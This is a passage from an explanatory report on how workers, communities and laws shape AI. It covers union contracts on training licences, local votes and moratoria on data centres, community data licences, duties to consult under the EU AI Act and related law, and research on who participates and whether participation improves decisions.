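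In 2023 the union reserved the right to argue that using writers' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law, but it did not win control over training. Three years later it made a little progress without a strike, reaching a surprise deal after roughly three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). According to the union's summary (WGA, 2026), the new contract preserves all the 2023 protections and requires companies to tell the union in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can request a discussion about the licence, including payment for writers.

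The new terms do not let the union block a licence or set its price. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, people with knowledge of the talks said the studios did not want to establish any compensation for AI licensing this time.

The union's health fund was a more urgent problem, strained by rising medical costs and a shortage of jobs. The studios agreed to put in a projected $280 million in new money. In return for the increases it needed, the union accepted a four-year contract, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026). Members may reasonably care more about medical cover than about a market for training licences that hardly exists yet. But the contract runs until 1 May 2030, and neither side can formally call for a new one until 90 days before that. If studios start selling scripts to AI companies in 2027, writers will only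 have a right to discuss the sales.

The memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026) binds only the companies on an attached list. If one of them breaks the contract, the union can take the claim to arbitration. An AI developer that copied scripts from the internet hasn't signed the agreement, so the union has to rely on courts and politicians. In November 2025, it joined a legal brief supporting a US court's decision that training AI on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

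Data labellers and content moderators do work that AI companies need, but they have much less bargaining power than screenwriters. Many work for contractors, often in countries with high unemployment, and the client can move the contract elsewhere. Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt how far such workers can opt out.

In Kenya, the outsourcing company Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a content moderator for Facebook, in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues. In early 2023 Sama stopped doing content moderation and laid off its moderators, more than 180 of whom sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. That May, more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the cases against Meta.

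That ruling matters because Meta had argued that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The ruling let the moderators pursue Meta itself, though it did not give them a contract with the company. A smaller campaign in the United States brought quicker results. Contract workers who rate Google's search results won a pay rise in early 2023 after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. Neither case gave workers a say over what the systems they help to train will do, and most of the world's data workers have no union.

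### Votes on where data centres go

A data centre's developer needs land, permits, electricity and often water, and American local governments control much of this through zoning. As under Oakland's surveillance ordinance, officials have to approve the project before it goes ahead, when refusing is still easy. Residents can use this to influence where AI's infrastructure goes, but it gives them no say over how anyone designs or uses a model.

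Local governments have recently begun using these powers much more. Of the 42 local measures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local officials, 33 date from 2026. Fourteen are moratoria, which pause new projects while officials study their effects and write rules. Another 23 change zoning, often by classing data centres as industrial buildings or requiring a public hearing for each one. Noise, water and household electricity bills come up repeatedly in the collection, which is not exhaustive.

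New York went further on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide data center moratorium. For up to a year, it pauses permits for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more while the state works out how to regulate them (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*).

Voters have been even less welcoming to data centres than officials have. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. By 4 November 2026, people had voted on 47 local measures about data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, either by imposing new restrictions or by rejecting proposals that would have encouraged development. In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban.

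These places are not a random sample, because opponents have to organise to get a measure onto a ballot, and residents who are happy with their data centre have little reason to hold a vote. Still, supporters of development could also campaign and vote, and they lost almost every time.

Many of the restrictions are also modest. An 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis city council on a 6–6 vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5. Boise adopted a moratorium a week after the November elections, when it had no applications for very large data centres. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves the more lasting power to approve or reject tax incentives for data-centre developers before the city offers them.

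Residents do not always get a vote on data centres. In Frederick County, Maryland, they sought a referendum on the county council's decision to open 2,614 acres to data centres. The state's supreme court blocked it, partly because Maryland does not allow referendums on zoning ordinances. The county then reached an agreement with the developer.

Some officials think the opposition to data centres rests on bad information. One local government interviewee told the Federation of American Scientists that the national movement was "largely misinformed or uninformed", and said they spent most of the time trying to establish "a common understanding of facts". Several interviewees had noticed that, over the previous six to twelve months, complaints had shifted from noise or distance from homes to data centres in general.

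Some opponents of data centres may be uninformed, but residents often cannot get the facts. Water utilities and environmental advocates complained that no standard reporting existed for individual facilities, so they could not check whether a data centre used as much water as its developer had promised. In DeKalb, Illinois, the agreement with the developer makes building plans confidential and lets the company ask for redactions when somebody requests public records. A government that accepts such terms helps keep its residents uninformed. Other opponents may understand the project well and still not want it.

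### What communities get in exchange

A local government willing to host a data centre can bargain over the terms. A community benefits agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on nuisance. The Federation of American Scientists used public records requests to obtain most of the ten agreements it compared. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement, and the terms for St Louis, Missouri, do not seem to be final.

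Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community. Six mention water, six energy and five noise. The table shows the main terms of five of the ten.

| Place | What the developer promises | What the developer gets | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund; at most 20,000 gallons of water a day | No tax break in the agreement | Notice and time to fix the problem, then court in some cases |
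| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million for a community fund | Tax rebates worth an estimated $529 million | 60 days to fix the problem, then suspension, termination or legal action |
| El Paso, Texas | 50 full-time jobs | About $110 million in tax incentives for the first phase | Smaller incentives, or termination |
| Warrenton, Missouri | 70 jobs with average pay of at least $100,000; payments to emergency services | A tax break on equipment for 15 to 20 years | Extra payments |
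| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects; a noise limit of 55 decibels | A freeze on zoning rules during construction | 60 days to fix the problem, then arbitration and possibly court |

The headline payments can be misleading. In Cedar Rapids, the developer will get a tax rebate worth about 29 times what it will pay into the community fund. The city will still collect the rest of the tax, and it would collect nothing if the developer built elsewhere, so the deal may be worth having. But a city could offer no rebate and spend the full tax revenue as it likes. The terms for St Louis rule out tax breaks and still include almost $16 million for the community. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* doubts that any package of benefits could make up for the costs, and lists paying taxes as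 its first reform.

The strength of these agreements depends on their wording. In Pima County, Arizona, the financial figures in the agreement are only projections, and the developer decides how to spend the money. If the county thinks the developer has broken its commitment on renewable energy, the two sides must meet and then try nonbinding mediation. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements contains binding requirements on employment, but its entries for El Paso, Warrenton and St Louis describe financial penalties for creating too few jobs. These penalties are some of the firmest terms in the collection, because the city can apply them without proving how much harm it has suffered.

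Money set aside in advance is also easier to collect. Lancaster's developers backed their payments with a letter of credit, a bank's guarantee to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier guide, *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, recommends such letters because they allow enforcement without costly litigation.

Residents usually have to rely on the local government that signed the contract. In Lancaster, the city is responsible for enforcing the agreement, but the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* notes that political will and zoning law may limit enforcement. The agreement sets no decibel limit and provides for noise tests only if the city complains, which it may do only once every two years. A resident kept awake by the cooling fans therefore has to persuade the city to act, and may have to wait until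 the city is allowed to complain again.

An agreement can even reduce the community's power. In Frederick County, the county automatically breaks the contract if it later passes a rule that restricts the use of the site or reduces how much the developer can build there, and the developer can then seek damages. Developers need some protection, because they wouldn't spend billions on a site that the next council could close. But if the residents who failed to get a referendum elect a council that agrees with them, the county could owe damages when that council restricts the site.

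### Keeping the data

Communities can refuse to hand over data that AI developers want. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a project in which Māori speakers withheld recordings of their language from outside companies. According to Birhane and colleagues, the speakers argued that sharing the data would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future. The community drew up data sovereignty protocols to keep control of the recordings and the technology built from them.

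Masakhane is a network of more than 400 people working on African languages. Its members collected and checked the data themselves, voted on meeting agendas, and produced 46 benchmarks for machine translation from English into 39 languages. They chose to make this work open, so any student or small laboratory could build on it. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with far more computing power could profit most from it and become the recognised authorities on African languages.

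Refusing also has drawbacks. Te Hiku has to find its own money and engineers, and Māori speakers may wait longer for useful tools. Refusing gives Te Hiku leverage because good recordings of Māori are scarce, but it does not control all of them. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, partly on Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku could only object publicly. A community that speaks a widely recorded language would have far less leverage, since a developer could use other recordings.

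### Sharing data on conditions

Copyright law generally stops people from copying a photograph without permission. A licence gives them permission on certain terms. Someone who breaks the terms no longer has permission, so the owner can tell them to stop and, if they refuse, take them to court.

In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organisations write licences for their own images. One represents people with visual impairments in Kenya, and another represents people with dwarfism. Each had put together 400 photographs showing its members as they wanted AI image generators to show them. The organisations had reason to be careful, since people have used AI to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content, and the Kenyan organisation knew of pictures of disabled people that had become memes.

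The researchers interviewed the project leads of the three organisations for about 90 minutes each, taught them the basics of licensing in a webinar, and spent an hour with each on a worksheet. The worksheet offered two standard licences as starting points. CC0 lets anyone do anything with the images. CC BY-SA lets people copy and adapt them, even for profit, if they give credit and release whatever they make on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA and then added rules of their own.

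The Kenyan organisation allowed AI training and research but banned any changes to the photographs. The second organisation allowed most uses but banned others, such as facial recognition, policing and military work. The organisation for people with dwarfism banned use by for-profit companies and the media, and ruled out the pharmaceutical and entertainment industries entirely. It had long refused to help market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence states that its members "do not wish to be altered or changed".

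The worksheet let the organisations set limits that mattered to them and that standard licences don't cover. However, some of the rules they added contradict the licence they started from, which allows adaptation and commercial use. A developer who recognises the label "CC BY-SA" may not read the added rules.

The project also planned from the start to publish the data. The organisations were paid for their time, and the project asked them to release their photographs openly. They could choose the terms of sharing, but the worksheet did not offer the option of keeping the photographs to themselves, as Te Hiku did with its recordings. In this respect the exercise resembles co-design.

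The project leads quickly saw the problem of enforcement. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, would have to watch for misuse. Choksi and colleagues recommend that such websites record who downloads a dataset, handle requests to remove material and help communities document misuse, but they say that a licence cannot guarantee any of this.

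Once somebody has downloaded 400 photographs, the organisation cannot get them back. Other people can copy them without the licence attached, and it is rarely possible to tell from an image generator's output which pictures it was trained on. To enforce its terms, a small charity would have to discover the misuse, prove it, and pay a lawyer, perhaps in another country. Even then, a court may decide that training on copyrighted images is fair use, in which case a developer does not need the charity's permission and can ignore its conditions. The organisations therefore have a stake in the same legal argument as the screenwriters.

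The study involved only three project leads, and nobody has yet tested whether developers will follow the licences. The study also shows that an organisation's power is not the same as its members' power. In the organisation for people with dwarfism, an elected board makes major decisions by majority vote, but members from long-standing families "pull extra weight". A member who wanted the photographs to support medical research would have to persuade the board, and perhaps those families too.

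### What each kind of power can reach

The table compares what people can stop, what they can change, and what share of the benefits they can get.

| Source of power | Can stop | Can change | Can share in | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German works councils | Software that could monitor staff, until the two sides agree or a board decides | How the employer uses it | Compensation after some major changes | Customers, patients and workplaces without a council |
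| The writers' contract | Compulsory use of AI by writers | Pay, credit and disclosure | Whatever the union can negotiate from training licences | Writers at companies that did not sign, and viewers |
| Data workers' organising | Very little so far | Pay, in some campaigns | Damages, if they win in court | Most data workers |
| Local votes and moratoria | Construction in one area, sometimes only for a time | Rules on siting, noise and water | Nothing directly | People elsewhere whom the models affect |
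| Benefits agreements | Very little once the local government has signed | Limits on nuisance | Money and jobs | Residents who disagree with their local government |
| Keeping data | Outsiders' use of that data | What gets built with it | Tools and any income from them | Speakers whose recordings are already online |
| Data licences | Misuse that the owner can find and afford to challenge | Credit and permitted uses | Work that others release on the same terms | Organisations without money for lawyers |

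The power of workers and communities depends largely on how easily a company can go elsewhere. The screenwriters' union negotiates with all the major studios at once, so no studio can escape the terms by hiring members who would work for less. Moderators in Nairobi had no such protection when the work moved to another contractor. An AI developer that dislikes the terms on 400 photographs can do without them. A town that bans data centres protects itself but may send the developer to a poorer town that needs the money more, which is one argument for statewide rules like New York's.

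These powers are also easier to use over the inputs to AI than over its effects. In the invented hospital, the daughter who looks after her mother has no job there, owns no land the hospital needs, and holds no data it has to ask her for. If the hospital were in Germany, its works council might delay the tool on the grounds that it could track how nurses spend their time. The nurses could use the delay to raise her case, though they would not have to. To have power of her own, she would need a law that let her challenge the tool, or an association of carers strong enough to make the hospital's funders listen.

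## What engagement does the law require?

Laws on AI mostly require organisations to tell people about a system. They seldom require organisations to ask for those people's views, and almost never to get their agreement. In the invented example, a duty to inform would require the hospital to tell patients and carers that a tool will rank patients for home visits. A duty to consult would require it to ask for their views before deciding. If it also had a duty to respond with reasons, it would have to explain why it rejected any of those views. A duty to obtain consent would prevent it from going ahead until they agreed.

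Only a duty to obtain consent lets people block a decision, but a duty to give reasons has some force if a court can review those reasons. When a US federal agency issues a rule, it has to answer significant public comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to do so. This procedure does not cover most decisions to buy software.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its longest list of obligations applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Organisations must also tell other people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act does not require employers to ask workers what they think, although national labour law sometimes does,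 as in Germany.

Article 86 comes closest to a duty to respond with reasons. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the AI system played in it. This helps people understand their own cases, but the organisation does not have to answer objections to the system as a whole. Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues point out in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* that Article 86 also does not require anyone to tell people they have this right.

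Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before some high-risk systems go into use. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe, among other things, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

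Article 27 does not require the organisation to talk to the affected groups it lists in its assessment. If the hospital were a public body in the EU and its tool counted as high-risk, the hospital could name unpaid carers as an affected group, describe the risk of extra work for them, and complete the assessment without contacting the daughter or any other carer.

Consultation appears only in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, "where appropriate".

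To check whether this was typical of the Act, Ullstein and colleagues searched its recitals for words such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult". They found 12 recitals that proposed some form of participation by people who use an AI system or are affected by it. Eight proposed informing people and five proposed consulting or involving them (one did both). None of the recitals mentioned collaborating with people or giving them power. The researchers then compared these recitals with the binding articles. The articles mostly kept the duties to inform, but the only one that explicitly promoted stakeholder participation was Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

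Ullstein and colleagues also found obligations that companies could choose to meet through participation. These cover risk management, data, testing, information and impact assessment. For example, a developer has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, and could ask the people who would bear it. The Act permits this but gives a developer little reason to do it.

### What Parliament had wanted

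The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include a fundamental rights assessment. The European Parliament added one in its amendments, adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Under Parliament's version, employers would have had to consult workers' representatives, with the aim of reaching an agreement, before using high-risk AI at work. Organisations other than small firms would also have had to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond.

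Member states contested the assessment in the Council, according to the legal scholar Gill-Pedro. Negotiators kept it but dropped the duties to consult. Parliament's version would still have left the decision with the organisation, although six weeks would have given a carers' association time to read a proposal and tell a newspaper about it.

The duties that survived do not apply yet. Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

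Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system first sold in mid-2027 without ever having to carry out the Article 27 assessment of its effect on applicants' rights.

### An older duty in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, imposes a firmer duty to consult than the AI Act does. Before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must assess the effects. Where appropriate, it also "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives" (Article 35). Under European guidelines, an organisation that skips this step should record its reasons.

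"Where appropriate" gives the organisation wide discretion to skip it. The duty also covers only the people whose data the organisation uses, so the hospital might ask patients for their views without asking the daughter for hers.

The 2026 amendments let organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment in the assessment required by Article 27. This avoids duplication and could bring in the views of any patients they consulted. But AWO (2023), in a legal opinion written while the Act was being negotiated, warned that data protection assessments in practice tend to emphasise security and confidentiality over wider risks to rights. A hospital that copies its answers may explain in detail how it stores patients' records but say little about who loses visits.

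### From a global standard to a narrower directive

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies everywhere. Under Principle 18, a company should assess its human rights risks through "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups", as appropriate to its size and circumstances. According to the commentary, it should consult people directly and allow for language and other barriers. If direct consultation is impossible, it should consider alternatives such as consulting independent experts. The principles are not binding, so a company that ignores them does not break a law, though it may lose customers or investors.

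A voluntary standard can still be useful to a willing company. ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) builds on the Guiding Principles. ECNL tested the framework with the messaging platform Discord, on models that detect abuse, and with the city of Amsterdam, on bicycles that scan public spaces. It attributes much of the Discord pilot's success to support from the company's chief legal officer and senior director of policy. Although ECNL is reporting on its own project, its account shows how much voluntary engagement depends on a few senior people.

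The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive made consultation compulsory for some large companies. Under the 2024 version, they had to consult stakeholders when gathering information about harm, planning how to prevent or correct it, deciding whether to end or suspend a business relationship, choosing remedies and, where appropriate, setting indicators to monitor progress. Stakeholders could ask for more information, and a company that refused had to justify the refusal in writing. This duty to give reasons did not cover the company's final decision.

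A revision adopted in early 2026 narrowed these duties before any company had to comply. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. These companies no longer have to consult stakeholders about ending a business relationship or about indicators. The definition of stakeholders no longer includes consumers or environmental groups in their own right, and communities count only if the company could affect them "directly". The revision also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims could sue.

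The directive would have had a limited effect on AI in any case. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers and some distribution of its products, but not what customers do with those products. An AI company might have to consult the data labellers in its supply chain, but not people denied loans by a customer that uses its software.

### US federal agencies

In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issued a memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI. For systems that could affect people's rights, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and use the feedback in their decisions. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply.

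The Trump administration replaced the memorandum four months later. Its April 2025 version keeps the requirements for testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" AI. Agencies should still gather feedback from "end users and the public" where appropriate, but the requirement no longer singles out affected communities. The end users of a fraud-detection system are the officials who read its alerts. An agency could test the software with them and publish a general request for comments without approaching the people whose benefits it might stop.

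Under both memoranda, an agency is supposed to stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements, but its chief AI officer can waive them. Neither memorandum gives members of the public a right to sue. A law could do more than a memorandum, which the next administration can withdraw. Ullstein and colleagues cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in June 2025. It would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders when they assess an algorithm's impact.

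### Free, prior and informed consent

International standards on Indigenous peoples contain the strongest model of engagement, which is free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody has coerced or bribed the people concerned, prior if they are asked before the decision, and informed if they understand what they are agreeing to. The community decides through its own institutions and can refuse.

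The main text is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). Article 10 prohibits relocating Indigenous peoples from their lands without their consent. Article 32 is weaker, because it requires states to consult them "in order to obtain" consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Many governments read this as a duty to seek consent, but many Indigenous organisations read it as a right to refuse. The declaration is not a treaty, so its legal force depends on other law. The Philippines has required consent by statute since 1997, and in 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

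These rules could apply directly to a data centre on Indigenous land, but applying them to data requires a further argument. Article 11 of the declaration requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent, which could arguably cover recordings used to train a model. Indigenous organisations have done more than governments to extend the idea to data. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance (2019) include "authority to control" data, and Te Hiku Media applied a similar principle when it kept its Māori recordings from outside companies.

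A dispute in Arizona shows why consent to one use of data should not count as consent to all. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. AI developers face the same problem when they train a general-purpose model on data that people shared for another purpose.

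This model is hard to extend to everyone an AI system affects. Indigenous peoples have a claim to govern themselves, and many have institutions that can give or refuse consent for the whole group. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam have neither, and if each could refuse, one person could stop a system the others wanted. Consent is easier to justify where an identifiable community controls something a developer wants, such as its land or language.

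The table shows the most that each instrument requires organisations to do for affected people as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Strongest duty | Legal status | If an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Inform | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Assess the effects on people, without having to consult them | Applies from December 2027 | Mostly for each country to decide |
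| GDPR, Article 35 | Consult, where appropriate | Applies now | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Due diligence directive | Consult | Companies must comply from July 2029 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UN Guiding Principles | Consult | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| US memorandum of 2025 | Gather feedback, where appropriate | Binds federal agencies | The agency should stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
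| Free, prior and informed consent | Obtain consent | Binding only under some treaties and national laws | A court may stop the project or order compensation |

### A right to AI

Mushkani and colleagues propose a general "Right to AI" that would not depend on owning land or data. They model it on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape the places where they live. The right would belong to communities as well as individuals and let them help set a system's goals, its use of data and the risks it may take, whereas a right to an explanation belongs to one person and concerns one decision.

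They give four arguments for it. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Models trained on large datasets may miss the values of minorities. If a few companies control the systems that filter information, they can narrow what everyone else comes to believe. And because society produces the data, society should help govern it.

The data argument is the most specific to AI, but it may justify paying people rather than giving them a vote. Anyone arguing from democracy has to explain why elected governments are not enough. One reason is that voters choose a government for many reasons at once, and a group as small as Amsterdam's welfare applicants can lose every time. But a right to shape AI also has to specify who must do what, and a general right against "AI" does not identify anyone a court could order to act.

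In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) makes the proposal more concrete by assigning the duties to cities. Residents would be entitled to notice, documentation, a share in decisions and a way to challenge them. Cities would write some of these duties into their contracts with suppliers, including access for auditors and dates on which a system must be reapproved or shut down.

Residents would also be entitled to have their disagreements represented. In a workshop in Montreal, residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an AI model, one of which Mushkani had trained on local people's preferences. They preferred the locally trained version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani argues that a city should respond to so much indecision with more discussion rather than remove it as noise. The entitlements are still a proposal, and two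 neighbourhoods with an equal right to shape the same system could want opposite things.

### Can an enforceable duty become paperwork?

Even a binding duty may produce little more than paperwork. Someone in a legal department can complete an assessment from a template, and the organisation can treat the completed form as proof that it has dealt with the problem. FRA (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights based on interviews with providers, users and experts, found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. They are likely to rely heavily on whatever form they are given.

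For Article 27, that form will be a questionnaire from the EU's AI Office, which must help organisations comply "in a simplified manner", including through an automated tool. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments and has asked the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire. A question about which affected groups an organisation spoke to, and what changed as a result, would not create a duty to consult, but it would leave a record if the organisation gave no answer. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory procedure for the whole assessment.

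Records of an assessment matter more when outsiders can use them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) recommends that organisations document the discussions and decisions behind each assessment so that others can review them. The Act gives outsiders some access. Public authorities will generally have to publish a summary of their findings in an EU database, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the underlying documents through the market authority if they need them for their work. A legal duty to hand over documents can also give outsiders grounds to sue, as Oakland's surveillance ordinance did.

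The penalties for ignoring Article 27 are less certain because the Act's main list of fines covers breaches of Article 26 but omits Article 27. In most cases, each member state will therefore set its own penalties. Member states also decide how far they can fine public authorities, the main organisations that must do Article 27 assessments.

From December 2027, the daughter in the invented example could complain to the market authority that the hospital's assessment had overlooked carers. The authority would have to take her complaint into account, but it could not fault the hospital under Article 27 just for not consulting her.

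## When can participation do harm or lead to worse decisions?

Even if the law required the hospital to consult carers, consulting them could lead to a worse decision. The carers who came might not be typical, a few might steer the meeting for their own benefit, or months of discussion might delay a tool that other patients need. Some critics would advise the carers not to attend, because the hospital could use their attendance to defend a tool they oppose. Much of the evidence comes from housing and development projects, where researchers have had far more meetings to study than in AI.

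### Who speaks at planning meetings

When a Massachusetts town considers a new housing development, residents can speak at a public hearing of its planning or zoning board. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used the minutes of these hearings to find out who speaks. They studied proposals for more than one home in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. For each comment, they recorded the speaker's name and address and whether the person supported the project. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the state's voter file.

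| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

The researchers checked property records in one town, Arlington, where renters made up 39 per cent of residents but only 22 per cent of the 85 speakers. Some speakers also had unusual resources. One man had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars.

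Across all the towns, 63 per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing and 14.6 per cent supported it. But in a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in these places voted to keep Chapter 40B, a state law that promotes affordable housing. Even in Cambridge, where 80 per cent voted to keep the law, only 40 per cent of comments supported the proposed housing.

Voters in the referendum and speakers at the hearings were responding to different questions. Someone can want more affordable housing and sincerely object that a particular building will flood the street. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of about 40 percentage points to objections like this. The minutes also show only what the boards heard, not how often it changed their decisions.

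A more balanced mix of ages and sexes might not have closed the gap, because neither age nor sex predicted opposition among the speakers. Einstein and colleagues think the cause is that neighbours bear the noise and traffic, while the benefits of a new building are spread thinly over many people, some of whom live elsewhere. The invitation rules don't help either, because the law requires boards to send a notice to nearby property owners, so a tenant across the road may not get one.

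Making meetings easier to attend seems to do less than one might hope to make the speakers more representative. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) draws on transcripts of more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities, with over 100,000 speakers matched to voter records. About 62 per cent of the speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 per cent of other registered voters. When cities stopped letting people join by video or telephone, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

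Public pressure is unlikely to correct the imbalance. de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities and found that respondents preferred to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling them about the inequalities made them only slightly more interested in hearing from a renter.

All this is a good reason not to rely on open meetings, and probably not on open comment periods either, since both attract the most motivated people. The argument is weak for citizens' juries, because their organisers pick people at random. Porto Alegre's budget assemblies also showed that open meetings do not always favour the better-off.

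AI projects also often need participants who differ from the general public. A council of welfare recipients should resemble welfare recipients rather than the city's whole population. And if a hospital doesn't consult carers, its executives will decide without them, and executives are even less typical of carers than the few carers who can attend a meeting on a weekday afternoon.

### When local elites take over

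In development work, people worry more about who gets the money than about who speaks. Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory development and decentralisation for the World Bank in *Localizing Development* (2013). The Bank had put about $85 billion into local participatory development over the previous decade.

Mansuri and Rao distinguish organic participation, which people start themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor sets up. Participants in induced projects tended to be richer, better educated, better connected and more often male than non-participants. Spending usually followed the preferences of local elites, so the poor often gained less than their better-off neighbours. Elite capture was worse in remote, poor or very unequal places. The projects still did some good, including modest improvements in the quality of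 local infrastructure. Mansuri and Rao conclude that communities do better under a responsive government, and that participation cannot replace one.

Most engagement on AI is induced, so the warning applies. But there is little reason to capture a focus group, and much more to capture a board that can award contracts or a community fund like the one Cedar Rapids negotiated from a data-centre developer. Unlike most objections to participation, this one gets stronger as participants gain power, so people who want to move up Arnstein's ladder have the most reason to take it seriously.

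The risk of capture by a few members is a reason not to hand control to a community and then leave it alone. Elections within the group, published accounts and an outside body that hears complaints all make capture harder. Organisers should also look at who benefits, not only at who talks, since a forceful chair of a carers' association may dominate every meeting and still get a good deal for all the carers.

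### Why not leave it to elected governments?

A perfectly representative group with honest leaders would still not satisfy Himmelreich (2022), who in *Against “Democratizing AI”* opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. The first of the paper's five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

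1. Participation costs money and time and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification.
2. It can be justified where there is coercive power, a pervasive effect on people's lives, or a system of cooperation that people are involved in.
3. AI adds none of these. It coerces people only in sectors that were already coercive, such as the courts. The pervasive effects come from the structure of society, and AI does not create or extend systems of cooperation.
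4. Calls for participation in AI therefore do not justify its costs.

The third premise is the weakest. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody can separate a system's effects from those of society, because designers build values into the system and its use then reinforces them. In Amsterdam, for example, officials had to choose which measure of fairness the welfare model should meet.

Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow for the most serious cases. A welfare office has coercive power whether or not it uses software. If coercion gives applicants a claim to some say in how the office treats them, that claim also covers the software the office uses in dealing with them. The argument works better against a public vote on the design of a photo-editing app.

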